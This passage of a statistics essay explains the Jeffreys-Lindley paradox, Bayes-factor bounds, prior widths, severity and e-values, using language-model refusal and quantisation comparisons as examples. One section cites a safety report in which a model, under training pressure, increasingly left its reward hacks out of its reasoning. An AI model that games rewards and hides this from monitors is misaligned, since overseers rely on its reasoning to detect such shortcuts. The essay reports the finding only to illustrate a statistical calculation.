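| Also, larger changes no more plausible than smaller ones | 0.40 | 28% |

Berger and Sellke also explain the result without Bayesian terms. They imagine an astronomer who looks through records of past tests, half of which had true null hypotheses, and picks out the tests with z between 1.96 and 2. In this example, the null hypothesis is true in 30% of the selected tests. They calculate that in the long run the share would be at least 22%.

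Thomas Sellke, M. J. Bayarri and James Berger published a simpler bound in 2001, which needs only the p-value:

BF01 ≥ −e·p·ln p, for p below 1/e (about 0.37).

The bound comes from the distribution of p-values. If fine-tuning changed nothing, every p-value is equally likely, so the density is 1 everywhere. If it changed something, small p-values are more common. A simple family of densities that describes this is ξ·p^(ξ−1), with ξ between 0 and 1, where a lower ξ concentrates the p-values closer to zero. The density at the observed p is highest when ξ = −1/ln p, where it equals 1/(−e·p·ln p). Dividing the null's density of 1 by this maximum gives the bound, −e·p·ln p.

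For p = 0.048, the bound is 2.718 × 0.048 × 3.037, or about 0.40. If the prior odds are even, the probability of "no change" is again at least 28%.

The bounds show that a just-significant result is weak evidence in a sample of any size. Even with the alternative chosen to fit the data, the developer's counts can't reduce a 50% prior probability of "no change" to near 5%. The bounds don't depend on the sample size, so this problem is separate from the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox, as Berger and Sellke stress.

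The probabilities in the table are minimums rather than estimates, so they don't show that "no change" is probable. With 100,000 prompts, the developer would get the table's 28% only by assuming that any change was equally likely to be anywhere between −0.2 and +0.2 points and could not be larger. With a tau of five points, BF01 is about 10 instead of 0.40, and the posterior probability of no change is 91%.

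The bounds also depend on the starting odds. For the developer with 1,000 behaviours, of which ten have changed, the probability of "no change" is still at least 97.5% after a p-value of 0.048. For someone who started with only a 10% probability of no change, the minimum is about 4%. Berger and Sellke regard such a low starting probability as a blatant bias towards finding an effect. That criticism is fair when there is no particular reason to expect an effect, but fine-tuning alters a model's weights, so a developer may have good reason to expect some change.

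### A change too large for the paradox

These doubts don't apply to a large change measured on a reasonable number of cases. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes one such change. Google analysed a small training run that put pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. At the beginning of the run, the model failed to mention in its reasoning 11.2% of its reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended. By the end, it failed to mention 36.4%.

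The passage gives no sample size, but the paradox can't arise for a gap of 25.2 percentage points at any sample size. Suppose Google had examined 100 independent reward hacks at each stage. If the true share had stayed the same, the standard error of the difference would be about 6 points, so z would be 4.2 and the p-value about 0.00003. Even with a very wide tau of 50 points, the Bayes factor would be about 670 to 1 against "no change". With 1,000 reward hacks at each stage, z would be about 13.

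The 25-point gap would be just significant if there were only about 22 reward hacks at each stage. The standard error would then be about 13 points, and a gap of that size would be ordinary for a real change under the same prior. The Bayes factor would favour a change by about 1.5 to 1, which is weak support for the significance test's result. With fewer cases the gap wouldn't be significant, and with more cases the evidence against "no change" would be stronger by both methods.

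This calculation concerns only whether the share changed during the run. Google attributes the change to the pressure on the model's reasoning, citing a comparable run without this pressure in which the model mentioned reward hacks about equally often throughout.

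## How the assumed size of a change alters the verdict

A gap of 25 points is strong evidence of a change under almost any assumption about tau, the prior width. The invented result is much closer to the borderline. The refusal rate rose by 0.14 percentage points, with a z of 1.98, and whether this favours "a change" or "no change" depends on how large a change the developer expected:

| Prior width (tau) | BF01 | Posterior probability of "no change", from even odds | Prompts needed for the full contrast |
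|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2 points | 0.53 | 34% | 210 million |
| 1 point | 2.0 | 67% | 8.4 million |
| 5 points | 10 | 91% | 340,000 |
| 22.4 points (sigma) | 45 | 98% | 16,800 |

A 0.14-point rise in the refusal rate is ordinary for a real change if fine-tuning typically shifts the rate by 0.2 points, but unusually small if it typically shifts the rate by 5 points.

The last column shows the sample size at which a p-value of 0.05 coincides with a 95% posterior probability of "no change". This sample size is proportional to the flip rate divided by tau squared, so a tau five times smaller requires 25 times as many prompts. The figure of about 16,800 assumes that tau equals sigma, which puts 82% of the prior probability on changes larger than the flip rate allows. With a more realistic tau of one point, the required sample size is about 8.4 million prompts. An estimate that is just significant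 at that sample size would be only 0.015 points.

### Bartlett's correction

Lindley's formula hid this dependence on the prior until Bartlett restored the missing width of the interval.

An even spread over an interval of width I has a density of 1/I at every point. If the interval contains the estimate and is much wider than the standard error, the average density of the data under the alternative is also about 1/I. Dividing the density under the null by this average gives

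BF01 = I/(SE·√(2π)) · exp(−½z²).

Doubling I therefore doubles BF01, even though the data are the same. If the developer allows any change from −5 to +5 points, I is 10 points and BF01 is about 8, the same as when every split of the flips was equally likely. If the developer allows any change from −100 to +100 points, I is 200 points and BF01 is about 160.

Bartlett saw that an infinitely wide interval makes "no change" certain whatever the data, which he called a "silly answer". Wagenmakers and Ly found the same point in a 1935 paper by Jeffreys, who warned that someone with no information about the range of possible values could never infer a difference, however many observations they had. He later argued that people are rarely so ignorant, because the mere suggestion that a quantity is zero implies that it is probably fairly small.

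A refusal rate can't change by more than 100 points, which limits how far a large tau can push the verdict towards "no change". Other metrics, such as the log-probability that a model assigns to an answer, have no such limit, so a developer who picks an enormous tau to seem neutral can make any result favour "no change". *The Bayesian Way* (2025) explains that a large enough tau favours "no change" for any given estimate, even though a large enough estimate favours a change for any fixed tau.

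*Analogy making as the basis of statistical inference* (2025) argues that the result is paradoxical only to someone who believes a very wide prior represents ignorance, and calls that belief a fallacy. The refusal example supports this. A developer who spreads the prior under the alternative evenly from −100 to +100 points is claiming a 90% probability that any change exceeds ten points, which is a strong claim about fine-tuning that the data contradict.

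### One paradox or two?

Statisticians disagree about whether Bartlett's result is the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox or a separate problem. Robert (1993), in *A Note on Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, defined the paradox as a test always accepting a point null when the prior variance goes to infinity, and Villa and Walker (2015), in *On the Mathematics of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, describe it the same way. Lovric objects that Lindley kept the prior fixed and increased the sample size, and he calls the effect of increasing the prior variance Bartlett's anomaly.

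In his 2013 paper, Robert called the two interpretations mathematically equivalent. The formula for BF01 supports this, since it depends only on z and the ratio of tau to the standard error. Raising tau from one point to five multiplies this ratio by five, as does keeping tau at one point and using 25 times as many prompts. If z stays at 1.98, BF01 rises from 2 to 10 in both cases.

But the developer learns something only from the larger sample. With 2.5 million prompts, a z of 1.98 corresponds to an estimate of 0.028 points, so any change is probably tiny. Raising tau changes only an assumption and leaves the estimate at 0.14 points. The remedies also differ, because a realistic, finite tau prevents Bartlett's silly answer but doesn't stop BF01 from growing with the sample size when the p-value stays the same. Lovric's distinction is therefore worth keeping for a developer.

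In 1993, Robert tried to make an infinitely wide prior usable by adjusting the prior probability of the null. As the prior widens, this probability falls just fast enough to cancel the growth of BF01, so the decisions match those of an ordinary significance test. Villa and Walker point out that in the limit, the null has a prior probability of zero but a positive posterior probability, which is incoherent because no evidence can raise a hypothesis's probability from zero. If the prior probability falls more slowly, the test favours the null whatever the data, and if it falls faster, the test always favours the alternative. Robert now considers his solution flawed, for a related technical reason.

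### How far tau can reverse the result

Even when the prior's scale is finite, its value can determine which hypothesis the data favour. Robert (2015), in *The expected demise of the Bayes factor*, complained that the usual scale was largely arbitrary and asked to see how it affects the Bayes factor. Lovric (2025), in *The Bayes factor reversal paradox*, answered by proving that every significant result can favour either hypothesis, depending on the scale, tau.

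The proof follows BF01 as tau grows from zero:

1. When tau is zero, the alternative is identical to the null, so BF01 is 1.
2. If z is above 1 in either direction, widening the prior at first makes values near the estimate more plausible, and BF01 falls.
3. BF01 reaches its minimum when 1 + r² = z², where r is tau divided by the standard error.
4. Beyond that point, the prior gives more and more weight to changes that fit badly, and BF01 rises without limit.

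BF01 must therefore equal 1 again at exactly one value of tau, where (1 + r²)·ln(1 + r²) = z²r². For the invented result, BF01 falls to a minimum of 0.46 at a tau of 0.12 points and returns to 1 at 0.48 points. The same result is evidence for a change if the developer assumes a tau below 0.48 points, and evidence against a change if the assumed tau is larger.

Lovric gives the example of a clinical trial with 5,000 observations and a z of 1.96. The Bayes factor in favour of the null, BF01, is 0.62 if the prior standard deviation of the effect, tau, is 0.05 sigma, but 20.7 if tau is 2 sigma. That is a 33-fold difference between priors that he considers defensible. He notes that users of p-values at least agree on the p-value, and doubts that Bayes factors should be a default measure of evidence against point nulls.

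This problem arises in practice because the program JASP and the BayesFactor package for R use a default prior with a scale of about 0.707 sigma. The prior is a Cauchy distribution, which resembles a normal curve but gives more probability to very large values. In the invented example, 0.707 sigma is about 16 points, and the default would give odds of about 40 to 1 in favour of "no change". It may suit psychology experiments, where effects are often a sizeable fraction of sigma, but it makes little sense for a refusal rate that can't have changed by more than five points.

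Lovric's theorem applies to every significant result, but it matters mainly for weak ones. With 100,000 prompts and a z of 2.5, tau must exceed 1.6 points before the data favour "no change". At a z of 3, it must exceed 6.4 points, which is more than the flip rate allows. At a z of 4, it must exceed 210 points, which is more than any rate can change. For the invented result, no normal prior centred on zero can give odds of much more than 2 to 1 for a change, but a wide enough one can give almost any odds against it.

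### A prior that nearly ignores the sample size

A developer who chooses a single tau assumes one typical size of change. Fowlie (2020) looked for a prior with no preferred size in *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox*, so that BF01 would depend only on z, as the p-value does.

The only prior that keeps BF01 constant as the sample grows has a density proportional to 1/|change|. It gives equal probability to each tenfold range of sizes, so a change between 0.01 and 0.1 points is as plausible as one between 0.1 and 1 point. A larger sample shrinks the standard error, which amounts to measuring every change in smaller units. Because this prior has the same form in any units, BF01 doesn't change.

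The prior covers infinitely many tenfold ranges in both directions, so its total probability is infinite and it can't be used as it stands. Fowlie fixes this by cutting off the prior at the smallest and largest realistic changes. The sample size then has little effect until the estimate approaches one of these limits.

For refusals, the developer might choose limits of 0.01 and 5 points in either direction. With z fixed at 1.98, the results compare with those of a normal prior as follows:

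| Prompts | Estimate | BF01, normal prior with tau of 5 points | BF01, Fowlie's prior |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10,000 | 0.44 points | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| 100,000 | 0.14 points | 10 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.044 points | 32 | 1.2 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.014 points | 100 | 2.2 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0044 points | 315 | about 500 |

Over the first three rows, BF01 grows tenfold with the normal prior but only by about half with Fowlie's. In the last row, the estimate is below 0.01 points, the smallest change the alternative includes, so the data strongly favour "no change". Fowlie concludes that the paradox is inevitable in a large enough sample, but that it can be delayed long enough to matter in practice.

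This prior suits a developer who doesn't know whether to expect changes of hundredths of a point or of several points. Under it, the invented result is no evidence either way. But the developer still has to justify the two limits. A lower limit of 0.01 points is harder to justify from experience than a typical size, because few comparisons are precise enough to detect such a small change.

### Choosing tau before the test

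Wagenmakers and Ly argue that a developer who calls a tau of five points obviously too wide after getting an unwelcome BF01 of 10 is relying on hindsight. They say this is open to the same objection as judging the alternative by its best-fitting value, which is that no data could ever support "no change".

The reply is convincing about priors chosen after seeing the estimate, but it doesn't justify a prior that was unreasonable from the start. Someone who knew only how often the two models disagree could have rejected a tau of 22 points before the test. Using the total number of flips to limit the prior isn't hindsight, because you can't tell from the total how many went each way.

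Bartlett suggested another rule, narrowing the prior in proportion to the standard error, on the grounds that researchers who plan large samples expect small effects. Wagenmakers and Ly object that people also collect large samples because data are cheap or funding is plentiful. Their objection applies well to language models, where sending 100,000 prompts instead of 10,000 may take only a little more computing time, so the sample size is little evidence of how large a change the developer expects.

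Their main objection is that under Bartlett's rule, the data can never strongly support the null. This limit can be severe, as in Villa and Walker's own proposal, which sets the width to give the Bayesian test a chosen false-alarm rate. If that rate is 5% and the test rejects the null when its posterior probability is below 5%, their equations give a tau of about 2.1 standard errors (the paper prints 0.44, which doesn't satisfy them). BF01 then can't exceed about 2.3, even if a billion prompts yield an estimate of exactly zero.

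A better source for tau is the record of earlier changes. Jeffreys wrote that the true distribution of effects is unknown except as far as researchers can infer it from similar cases, and a company that fine-tunes models regularly has many similar cases. To extend the invented example, suppose the developer has records of 20 earlier customer-service models, each compared with its original on 10,000 prompts. The root mean square of the 20 net changes is 0.8 points. Part of this spread is sampling error, with a standard error of about 0.22 points per comparison. Variances add, so the developer subtracts that part:

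tau = √(0.8² − 0.22²) ≈ 0.77 points.

With this tau, BF01 for the new model is about 1.6. Twenty runs don't determine tau exactly, but over its plausible range of roughly 0.6 to 1.1 points, BF01 varies only from 1.2 to 2.3. The developer can therefore be fairly sure that the result is weak evidence.

Earlier runs can be used to set tau only if they resemble the new run and use the same metric. Most of the fine-tuned models that Cao and colleagues examined complied with at least ten percentage points more of the harmful requests, whereas the refusal rates of Anthropic's successive models on harmless requests differed by less than a tenth of a point. A tau based on the first kind of change would be far too wide for the second.

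A single standard deviation can also mislead if most earlier changes were tiny and a few were huge, because the huge ones inflate it. For a just-significant result in a large sample, BF01 depends almost entirely on how often changes close to the estimate occur. If 30% of earlier changes fell within half a point of zero, BF01 for the invented result would be about 2.6, however large the rest were. With enough records, a developer can use this proportion directly instead of fitting a normal curve.

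### Reanalysing published comparisons

Applying these calculations to real models requires the number of flips in each direction. Kübler and colleagues publish these counts for serving changes and for quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. Their comparisons don't cover fine-tuning, but the statistical problem is the same, because both versions of a model answer the same questions and the researchers want to know whether accuracy changed.

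The 25,282 questions come from six public benchmarks covering general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following. Nearly half are from one benchmark, MMLU-Pro. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the researchers used only 20,282 questions, leaving out the 5,000 mathematics questions because a formatting mismatch gave even the original model a score near zero.

Their main test pools all the benchmarks and applies a one-sided McNemar's test, which detects only a surplus of flips from right to wrong. A second test is based on the benchmark with the most significant drop, and a third combines the separate benchmarks' p-values. They count a degradation as significant if any of the three tests gives a p-value below 0.05.

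Three of their comparisons show how p-values and Bayes factors relate in practice. The first only reruns the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The other two store the model's cache, its working memory of the text so far, in 8 bits instead of 16. The p-values below come from the pooled test. The Bayes factors are new calculations from the published counts. They assume that, under the alternative, every share of degradations among the flips is equally likely. The last column allows only shares above one half, to match the one-sided test.

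| Comparison | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Fall in accuracy | p-value | BF01, change in either direction | BF01, drops only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8B model, plain rerun | 163 | 168 | −0.02 points | 0.63 | 14 | 18 |
| 70B model, 8-bit cache | 453 | 395 | 0.29 points | 0.025 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 8B model, 8-bit cache | 1,241 | 1,042 | 0.79 points | 0.0000169 | 1/150 | 1/300 |

Both methods give the expected answer for the rerun, in which 1.31% of the scores flipped, almost all on mathematics questions. They also agree about the 8B model with the 8-bit cache, where the odds favour a real drop by more than 100 to 1.

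For the 70B model, the pooled test gives a significant result, but the Bayes factors mildly favour "no change". The result is significant partly because the test is one-sided; a two-sided test would double the p-value to 0.0502. The Bayes factors favour "no change" partly because their prior allows any change up to the flip rate of 4.18 points, a wide range for a method meant to save memory with little or no loss of accuracy.

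The paper's other results suggest a narrower prior. Its eight other comparisons, with 8-bit versions of the two Llama models and Mistral Small, show effects ranging from a gain of 0.04 points to a loss of 0.79. After subtracting sampling error, as in the invented example, this spread gives a tau of about 0.33 points. The estimate is rough because there are only eight results and they share three baselines. With a normal prior of this width, BF01 for the 70B model is 0.47. If only drops are possible, it is 0.24, so the data now favour a drop by about 4 to 1.

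Kübler and colleagues write that their tests can confidently attribute a drop of 0.3% to real degradation, but their example, the 70B result, doesn't justify that confidence. Depending on the prior, the odds range from about 3 to 1 against a change to 4 to 1 in favour of a drop. A real drop is quite likely, but mainly because the same modification clearly harmed the smaller model.

The 8B result hardly depends on tau. Estimating tau from the other eight 8-bit comparisons gives about 0.2 points, and the odds are still about 70 to 1 in favour of a change. A normal prior would have to be more than 1,000 points wide to reverse the conclusion.

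It is less certain that the cache caused the whole drop. Because of a software bug, the researchers ran the mathematics questions for this version on one GPU instead of eight, and those questions account for 101 of the net 199 lost answers. Without them, the p-value is about 0.006, but BF01 with the equal-shares prior is 1.2, which is no evidence either way. Leaving them out is probably too cautious, though, because when the researchers changed only the number of GPUs, the model lost a net 18 mathematics answers, far fewer than 101.

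A developer can show how much the verdict depends on tau by choosing a value in advance and also reporting BF01 for the smallest and largest values that colleagues would accept. For the 8B model, every reasonable tau leads to the same conclusion about the full set of questions. For the 70B model, the conclusion changes at a tau of about one point, so any claim of a clear result in either direction relies heavily on the prior.

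Kübler and colleagues still have good reasons to use a significance test. They compare it with cruder rules from earlier work, which treat a model as degraded if its accuracy falls by more than two points or if at least 5% of its answers flip. The accuracy rule would miss both drops with the 8-bit cache. The flip rule would treat another 8-bit version of the 8B model as degraded because 8.71% of its answers flipped, even though it scored slightly higher than the original. McNemar's test requires no assumption about tau, and it flagged none of the four cases (reruns and hardware or software changes) that in theory should not degrade the model.

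The researchers don't recommend 0.05 as a general standard, and they warn that a model that barely passes may still have lost some accuracy. If a company requires an optimisation to lose no accuracy, a low p-value is a sensible reason to investigate before deployment, because a false alarm leads only to some extra testing. Even a confirmed drop need not rule out the 8-bit cache, since the researchers note that a faster or cheaper model can be worth a small loss of accuracy.

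## Raising the bar as the sample grows

One reply to the paradox is that researchers should demand smaller p-values as their samples grow, instead of keeping the threshold at 0.05. Lindley agreed that a fixed level has no justification. He pointed out that the theory of testing that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed in the 1930s, which balances false alarms against misses (failures to detect a real change), doesn't require one. He also cited Pearson's calculations of how the level would have to change with the sample size if the prior probabilities and the losses from the two errors stayed fixed.

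When the significance level is fixed at 5%, a larger sample reduces misses but leaves the false-alarm rate unchanged. *Changing the paradigm of fixed significance levels* (2013) therefore treats the paradox as a conflict between two frequentist rules, one that fixes the level and one that minimises a weighted sum of the two error probabilities. Under the second rule, both probabilities fall towards zero as the sample grows. *Adaptative significance levels in normal mean hypothesis testing* (2018) bases the weights on the loss each error would cause.

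### Where to put the cut-off

Datta, Polson and colleagues (2026), in *A New Look at Bayesian Testing*, work out the cut-off that minimises the expected number of errors. Suppose the developer reports a change whenever z is more than c in either direction. Raising c slightly has two effects:

- It prevents some false alarms, in proportion to the height of the null's bell curve at c, which is exp(−½c²)/√(2π).
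- It causes some misses, in proportion to how often real changes produce a z close to c. For a wide prior, this is roughly the prior's height at zero multiplied by the standard error.

With even prior odds, errors are fewest where these two quantities are equal. The main example in the paper uses a Cauchy prior with a scale of sigma, whose height at zero is 1/(π·sigma). Since the standard error is sigma/√n, the balance is

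exp(−½c²)/√(2π) = 1/(π√n), which gives c = √ln(πn/2).

Other smooth priors change the constant inside the logarithm, but c² still grows like ln n. The table gives the paper's cut-offs for 100, 1,000 and 100,000 observations, and two more calculated from the same formula. The last column applies them to a refusal test with a flip rate of 5%.

| Prompts | Cut-off for z | p-value at the cut-off | Smallest estimate that passes |
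|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 2.25 | 0.024 | 5.0 points |
| 1,000 | 2.71 | 0.007 | 1.9 points |
| 10,000 | 3.11 | 0.002 | 0.70 points |
| 100,000 | 3.46 | 0.0005 | 0.24 points |
| 1,000,000 | 3.78 | 0.0002 | 0.08 points |

The cut-off rises slowly enough that larger samples can still establish smaller changes. With fewer than about 30 observations, it is below 1.96, so the rule is more lenient than the usual test.

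Datta and colleagues give the example of a z of 1.96 from 1,000 observations, which falls short of the cut-off of 2.71 and has a BF01 of 5.8 in favour of the null. The invented result falls much further short, with a z of 1.98 against a cut-off of 3.46 and a BF01 of about 56. But this cut-off is based on a prior even wider than the JASP default, which was already far too wide for refusals. With the tau of 0.77 points that the developer estimated from earlier runs, the cut-off is 2.20, and the result only narrowly misses it.

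The choice of prior also determines whether a higher bar reduces errors at all. Suppose again that the developer makes 10,000 comparisons with 100,000 prompts each, and that half of them involve a real change:

| Real changes follow | Cut-off | False alarms | Misses | All errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cauchy prior, scale 22 points | 1.96 | 250 | 20 | 270 |
| Cauchy prior, scale 22 points | 3.46 | 3 | 35 | 38 |
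| Normal prior, tau 0.77 points | 1.96 | 250 | 711 | 961 |
| Normal prior, tau 0.77 points | 2.20 | 140 | 796 | 936 |
| Normal prior, tau 0.77 points | 3.46 | 3 | 1,241 | 1,244 |

The higher cut-off removes most of the errors if real changes are usually very large. If they are usually below one point, the best cut-off is barely better than 1.96, and 3.46 is worse than both. A developer who adopts the published cut-offs without checking the prior could therefore make more errors than one who keeps the 0.05 significance level.

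A frequentist can't avoid this choice, because the probability of missing a change depends on its size. Cousins explains that the best balance between false alarms and misses is undefined when the alternative includes changes arbitrarily close to zero, unless someone assigns weights to the possible sizes. Jack Good suggested a rule of thumb that needs no such weights. It multiplies the p-value by √(n/100) to standardise it to a sample of 100, but Cousins writes that it doesn't seem to have attracted a following.

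Cousins (2010) quotes, in a set of slides, an argument for keeping the same cut-off as the sample grows. Like Bartlett's rule, the argument assumes a prior that narrows in step with the standard error, so that a given p-value is equally strong evidence at every sample size. This assumption is as hard to defend for language models as Bartlett's rule is.

### What a rejection in a large sample warrants

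The strongest frequentist reply keeps the significance threshold and changes what a researcher may conclude from a rejection. Spanos (2019), in *Revisiting the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, argues that a small p-value in a large sample is not a problem, because a sensitive test should detect tiny changes. The mistake is to treat the rejection as evidence of a large change. He doubts that lowering the significance level can solve this. A test's power depends on more than the sample size, so the available rules for lowering the level as the sample grows are crude. A stricter level also encourages the opposite mistake of reading a failure to reject as evidence for the null.

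His remedy is severity, an idea he credits to the philosopher Deborah Mayo. After a rejection, the researcher considers claims of the form "the change is larger than γ". The severity of such a claim is the probability that the test would have produced a smaller estimate than the observed one if the true change were only γ. If that probability is high, the data support the claim. For the invented result, severity is the area of a standard bell curve below 1.98 − γ/SE:

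| Claim | Severity |
|---|---:|
| Refusals rose | 0.98 |
| Refusals rose by more than 0.05 points | 0.90 |
| Refusals rose by more than 0.10 points | 0.71 |
| Refusals rose by more than 0.14 points | 0.50 |
| Refusals rose by more than 0.20 points | 0.20 |
| Refusals rose by more than 0.30 points | 0.01 |

Severity corrects for sample size without a prior. Spanos uses 0.9 as an example of a severity threshold. By that standard, the developer may claim a rise of more than about 0.05 percentage points, or 50 extra refusals in 100,000 prompts, but not a rise of more than 0.1 points. The same z would support a claim of a rise of more than 0.49 points if it came from 1,000 prompts, but only 0.005 points if it came from ten million.

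Spanos applies the method to an example from the statistician Mervyn Stone, in which a theory predicts that exactly 20% of particle collisions will be of a certain type. In the data, 106,298 of 527,135 collisions (20.165%) were of that type. The p-value is 0.0027, but the Bayes factor is about 8 in favour of the theory. At a severity of 0.9, the data warrant only the claim that the true share exceeds 20.095%. Spanos leaves physicists to decide whether a discrepancy that small matters.

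In reply to an earlier version of this argument, Robert objects that severity adds a second threshold, 0.9, no less arbitrary than the first. The user must then also judge whether the warranted discrepancy is large enough to matter, which he thinks amounts to using an unstated loss function. He also points out that Spanos chose a significance level of 0.003 for the collisions "because of the large sample size", just above the observed p-value. There is no theory of how fast the level should fall as the sample grows, so Spanos could have based his choice on the data.

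Robert is right that someone has to decide which changes matter, but a developer has to decide that under any method. A more serious limitation is that severity ignores how plausible a change was beforehand. If the same counts had followed a mere change of hardware, the severity calculation would still warrant the claim of a rise of more than 0.05 points, although the result would almost certainly be a false alarm. Severity measures how large a change the data could support, and is most useful when there are independent reasons to believe that something changed. In this example, it gives the same number as the lower end of an ordinary one-sided 90% confidence interval, which most readers will find easier to interpret.

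### Five sigma

Particle physicists conventionally require an estimate at least five standard errors from the null ("five sigma") before they claim a discovery, which corresponds to a one-sided p-value of about 3 in 10 million. Two collaborations at CERN reported results at about this level in July 2012, when they announced the particle later identified as a Higgs boson.

Cousins traces the five-sigma rule to the 1960s, when physicists searched so many histograms for bumps that might be new particles that chance alone produced impressive ones. Later experiments failed to confirm many of the claimed particles, and in 1968 the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld advised theorists to wait for nearly five sigma. The high bar also gave crude protection against mistakes in modelling the detector. It did not come from a calculation about sample size.

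Cousins calls the idea of a universal five-sigma rule mythology. A single threshold doesn't account for how plausible the claim was beforehand, and some physicists apply it even after correcting for the number of places searched, or when there was only one place to look. He thinks experienced physicists also consider the confidence interval, their prior beliefs and the consequences of a mistake.

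A developer who tests 1,000 behaviours is in a similar position to the physicists with their histograms, but can correct for the number of tests directly, with a method such as the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. For one behaviour chosen in advance, five sigma is very strict. With 100,000 prompts, it would require a change of 0.35 percentage points in the refusal rate. Datta and colleagues' cut-off would reach five sigma only at about 46 billion observations.

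A tiny effect can still clear a high bar if the sample is large enough. In the late 1970s, physicists at the SLAC laboratory scattered about ten billion electrons and found a left-right asymmetry of about one part in 10,000, which was about ten standard errors from zero. The result supported a theory of the weak force whose creators won the Nobel Prize in 1979.

### Looking at the data more than once

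All these cut-offs assume that the developer analyses the data once. But a developer monitoring a model may check the result after every batch of prompts and stop as soon as it looks significant. If nothing has changed, ten evenly spaced checks at the 0.05 level give a false-alarm probability of about 19%. Lindley noted that someone who can continue indefinitely is certain to reach significance, even if the null is true.

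E-values solve this problem. *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) explains an e-value as the money a bettor has after starting with $1 and betting against the null hypothesis. If the null is true, the bettor can't expect to make a profit, however they bet, so a large e-value is evidence against the null.

In the refusal test, the developer can bet on the direction of each flip. If they bet as though 51% of flips go towards refusal, each flip towards refusal multiplies their money by 1.02 and each flip away multiplies it by 0.98. After 2,570 flips towards refusal and 2,430 away, $1 would have become about $6. Betting on 55% would have lost almost everything. Even betting on the observed share of 51.4%, which nobody could have known in advance, would have turned $1 into only $7.10.

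If the null is true, the probability that the money ever reaches $1/α is at most α, a result known as Ville's inequality. A developer who reports a change only when the e-value reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, however often they check. Richter and colleagues built their auditing test on this principle. Chugg and colleagues add that researchers can multiply e-values from successive independent experiments, even if they ran the later ones only because the earlier ones looked promising. However, a small e-value is not necessarily evidence for the null, because cautious betting wins little even when the null is false.

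Datta and colleagues say that this guarantee does not also resolve the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox, because the threshold of 1/α stays the same as the sample grows. They convert it into a cut-off of √(2·ln(1/α)) for z, which is 2.45 at the 0.05 level, whereas the Bayesian cut-off keeps rising. In their view, e-values are meant to limit false alarms, while the Bayesian cut-off is meant to minimise expected errors.

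The figure of 2.45 is a minimum that applies only if the developer bets on exactly the change the data turn out to show. In practice, the developer has to bet on a range of sizes. The inverse of BF01 is such a bet, and it is a valid e-value when the null is a single point. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) calculates it for two clinical trials with the same z of 2.12 and the same prior. The e-value is 2.19 in the smaller trial and 0.27 in the larger one, where the standard error is ten times smaller. Both are far below the threshold of 20. With a tau of 0.77 points, the refusal test would need a z of 3.3 to reach 20 with 100,000 prompts, and 3.6 with a million. An e-value based on a fixed prior therefore needs a larger z to reach the same threshold as the sample grows.

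### What a higher bar misses

Any higher cut-off makes real changes harder to detect. If refusals truly rose by 0.2 points, a test with 100,000 prompts would detect it 81% of the time with a cut-off of 1.96, but only 26% with 3.46. Restoring the 81% detection rate would take about 250,000 prompts.

These misses matter most when the behaviour is rare and harmful. Suppose that on 12 of the developer's 100,000 prompts, the original and fine-tuned models also differ in whether they give dangerous instructions, and that in 11 of those cases only the fine-tuned model gives them. The net change is only 0.01 percentage points, but a service that answers ten million similar prompts a day would give about 1,000 more dangerous answers daily. McNemar's z is 2.9, which exceeds the usual cut-off but not the stricter one of 3.46.

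The higher cut-off is wrong in this case because it treats the result as one from 100,000 observations, although only the 12 flips carry information about the net change. The Cauchy prior that corresponds to this cut-off has a scale of 1.1 percentage points, about 90 times the largest change that 12 flips allow, and gives odds of 6 to 1 in favour of no change. If every split of the 12 flips is instead equally likely under the alternative, the odds are 26 to 1 in favour of a change. For rare behaviours, a developer should therefore base the cut-off on the number of flips, which gives about 1.7 for 12 flips under the same formula.

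The two errors are also not equally serious, since a false alarm about dangerous instructions leads to more testing, while a miss may lead to harm. In Datta and colleagues' analysis, unequal losses shift the cut-off by a constant without changing how it grows. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, c² falls by 2·ln 10, or about 4.6. With 100,000 prompts, this lowers the published cut-off from 3.46 to 2.71. With a tau of 0.77 points, it lowers the cut-off from 2.20 to about 0.4. A developer who weighs the errors this way should investigate the 0.14-point rise in refusals, even though "no change" is still slightly more probable.

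## When "exactly no change" can be true

The Bayesian calculations so far have assigned a positive prior probability, usually 50%, to a net change of exactly zero. If the developer instead spread all the probability smoothly over the possible changes, each value, including zero, would have a prior probability of zero, and no data could raise it. The developer therefore needs a reason to single out zero, and whether there is one depends on the metric and on what was done to the model.

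### Metrics that vary continuously

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Researchers often measure how well a model predicts a set of texts by its mean log-probability, which is the average logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that came next.

Fine-tuning almost never leaves a model's mean log-probability exactly unchanged. If a model had only two weights, each pair of weights would be a point on a map, and the height at that point would be the mean log-probability. The points at exactly the original model's height form a contour line. A line has no area, so training that doesn't aim for the line has essentially no chance of landing on it. The same reasoning applies with billions of weights, where the points of equal height form a surface with no volume. Some training methods penalise departures from the original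 model's outputs, but the penalty only makes the change smaller.

There are exceptions, most of them accidents:

- **The training never took effect.** Low-rank adaptation, a cheap and common way to fine-tune, leaves the original weights alone and adds the product of two small matrices to them. One of the matrices starts at zero, so the adapted model is identical to the original until the first training step. It stays identical if a faulty script never updates the matrices.
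- **Rounding erased the updates.** In the 16-bit format bfloat16, neighbouring numbers around 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, so a training step of 0.00001 rounds back to where it started. Developers usually train with a more precise copy of the weights, but small changes can still disappear when they convert the finished model to 16 bits. The spacing is finer for smaller weights, so it is unlikely that every weight rounds back.
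- **The changed weights play no part in the test.** For example, training might alter only the input values for a token that never occurs in the prompts.

In all these cases, the averages agree because the two models give identical outputs. Two models that behave differently could also have exactly the same average, since computers can represent only finitely many different numbers, but such a tie is too improbable to justify giving it a noticeable share of the prior.

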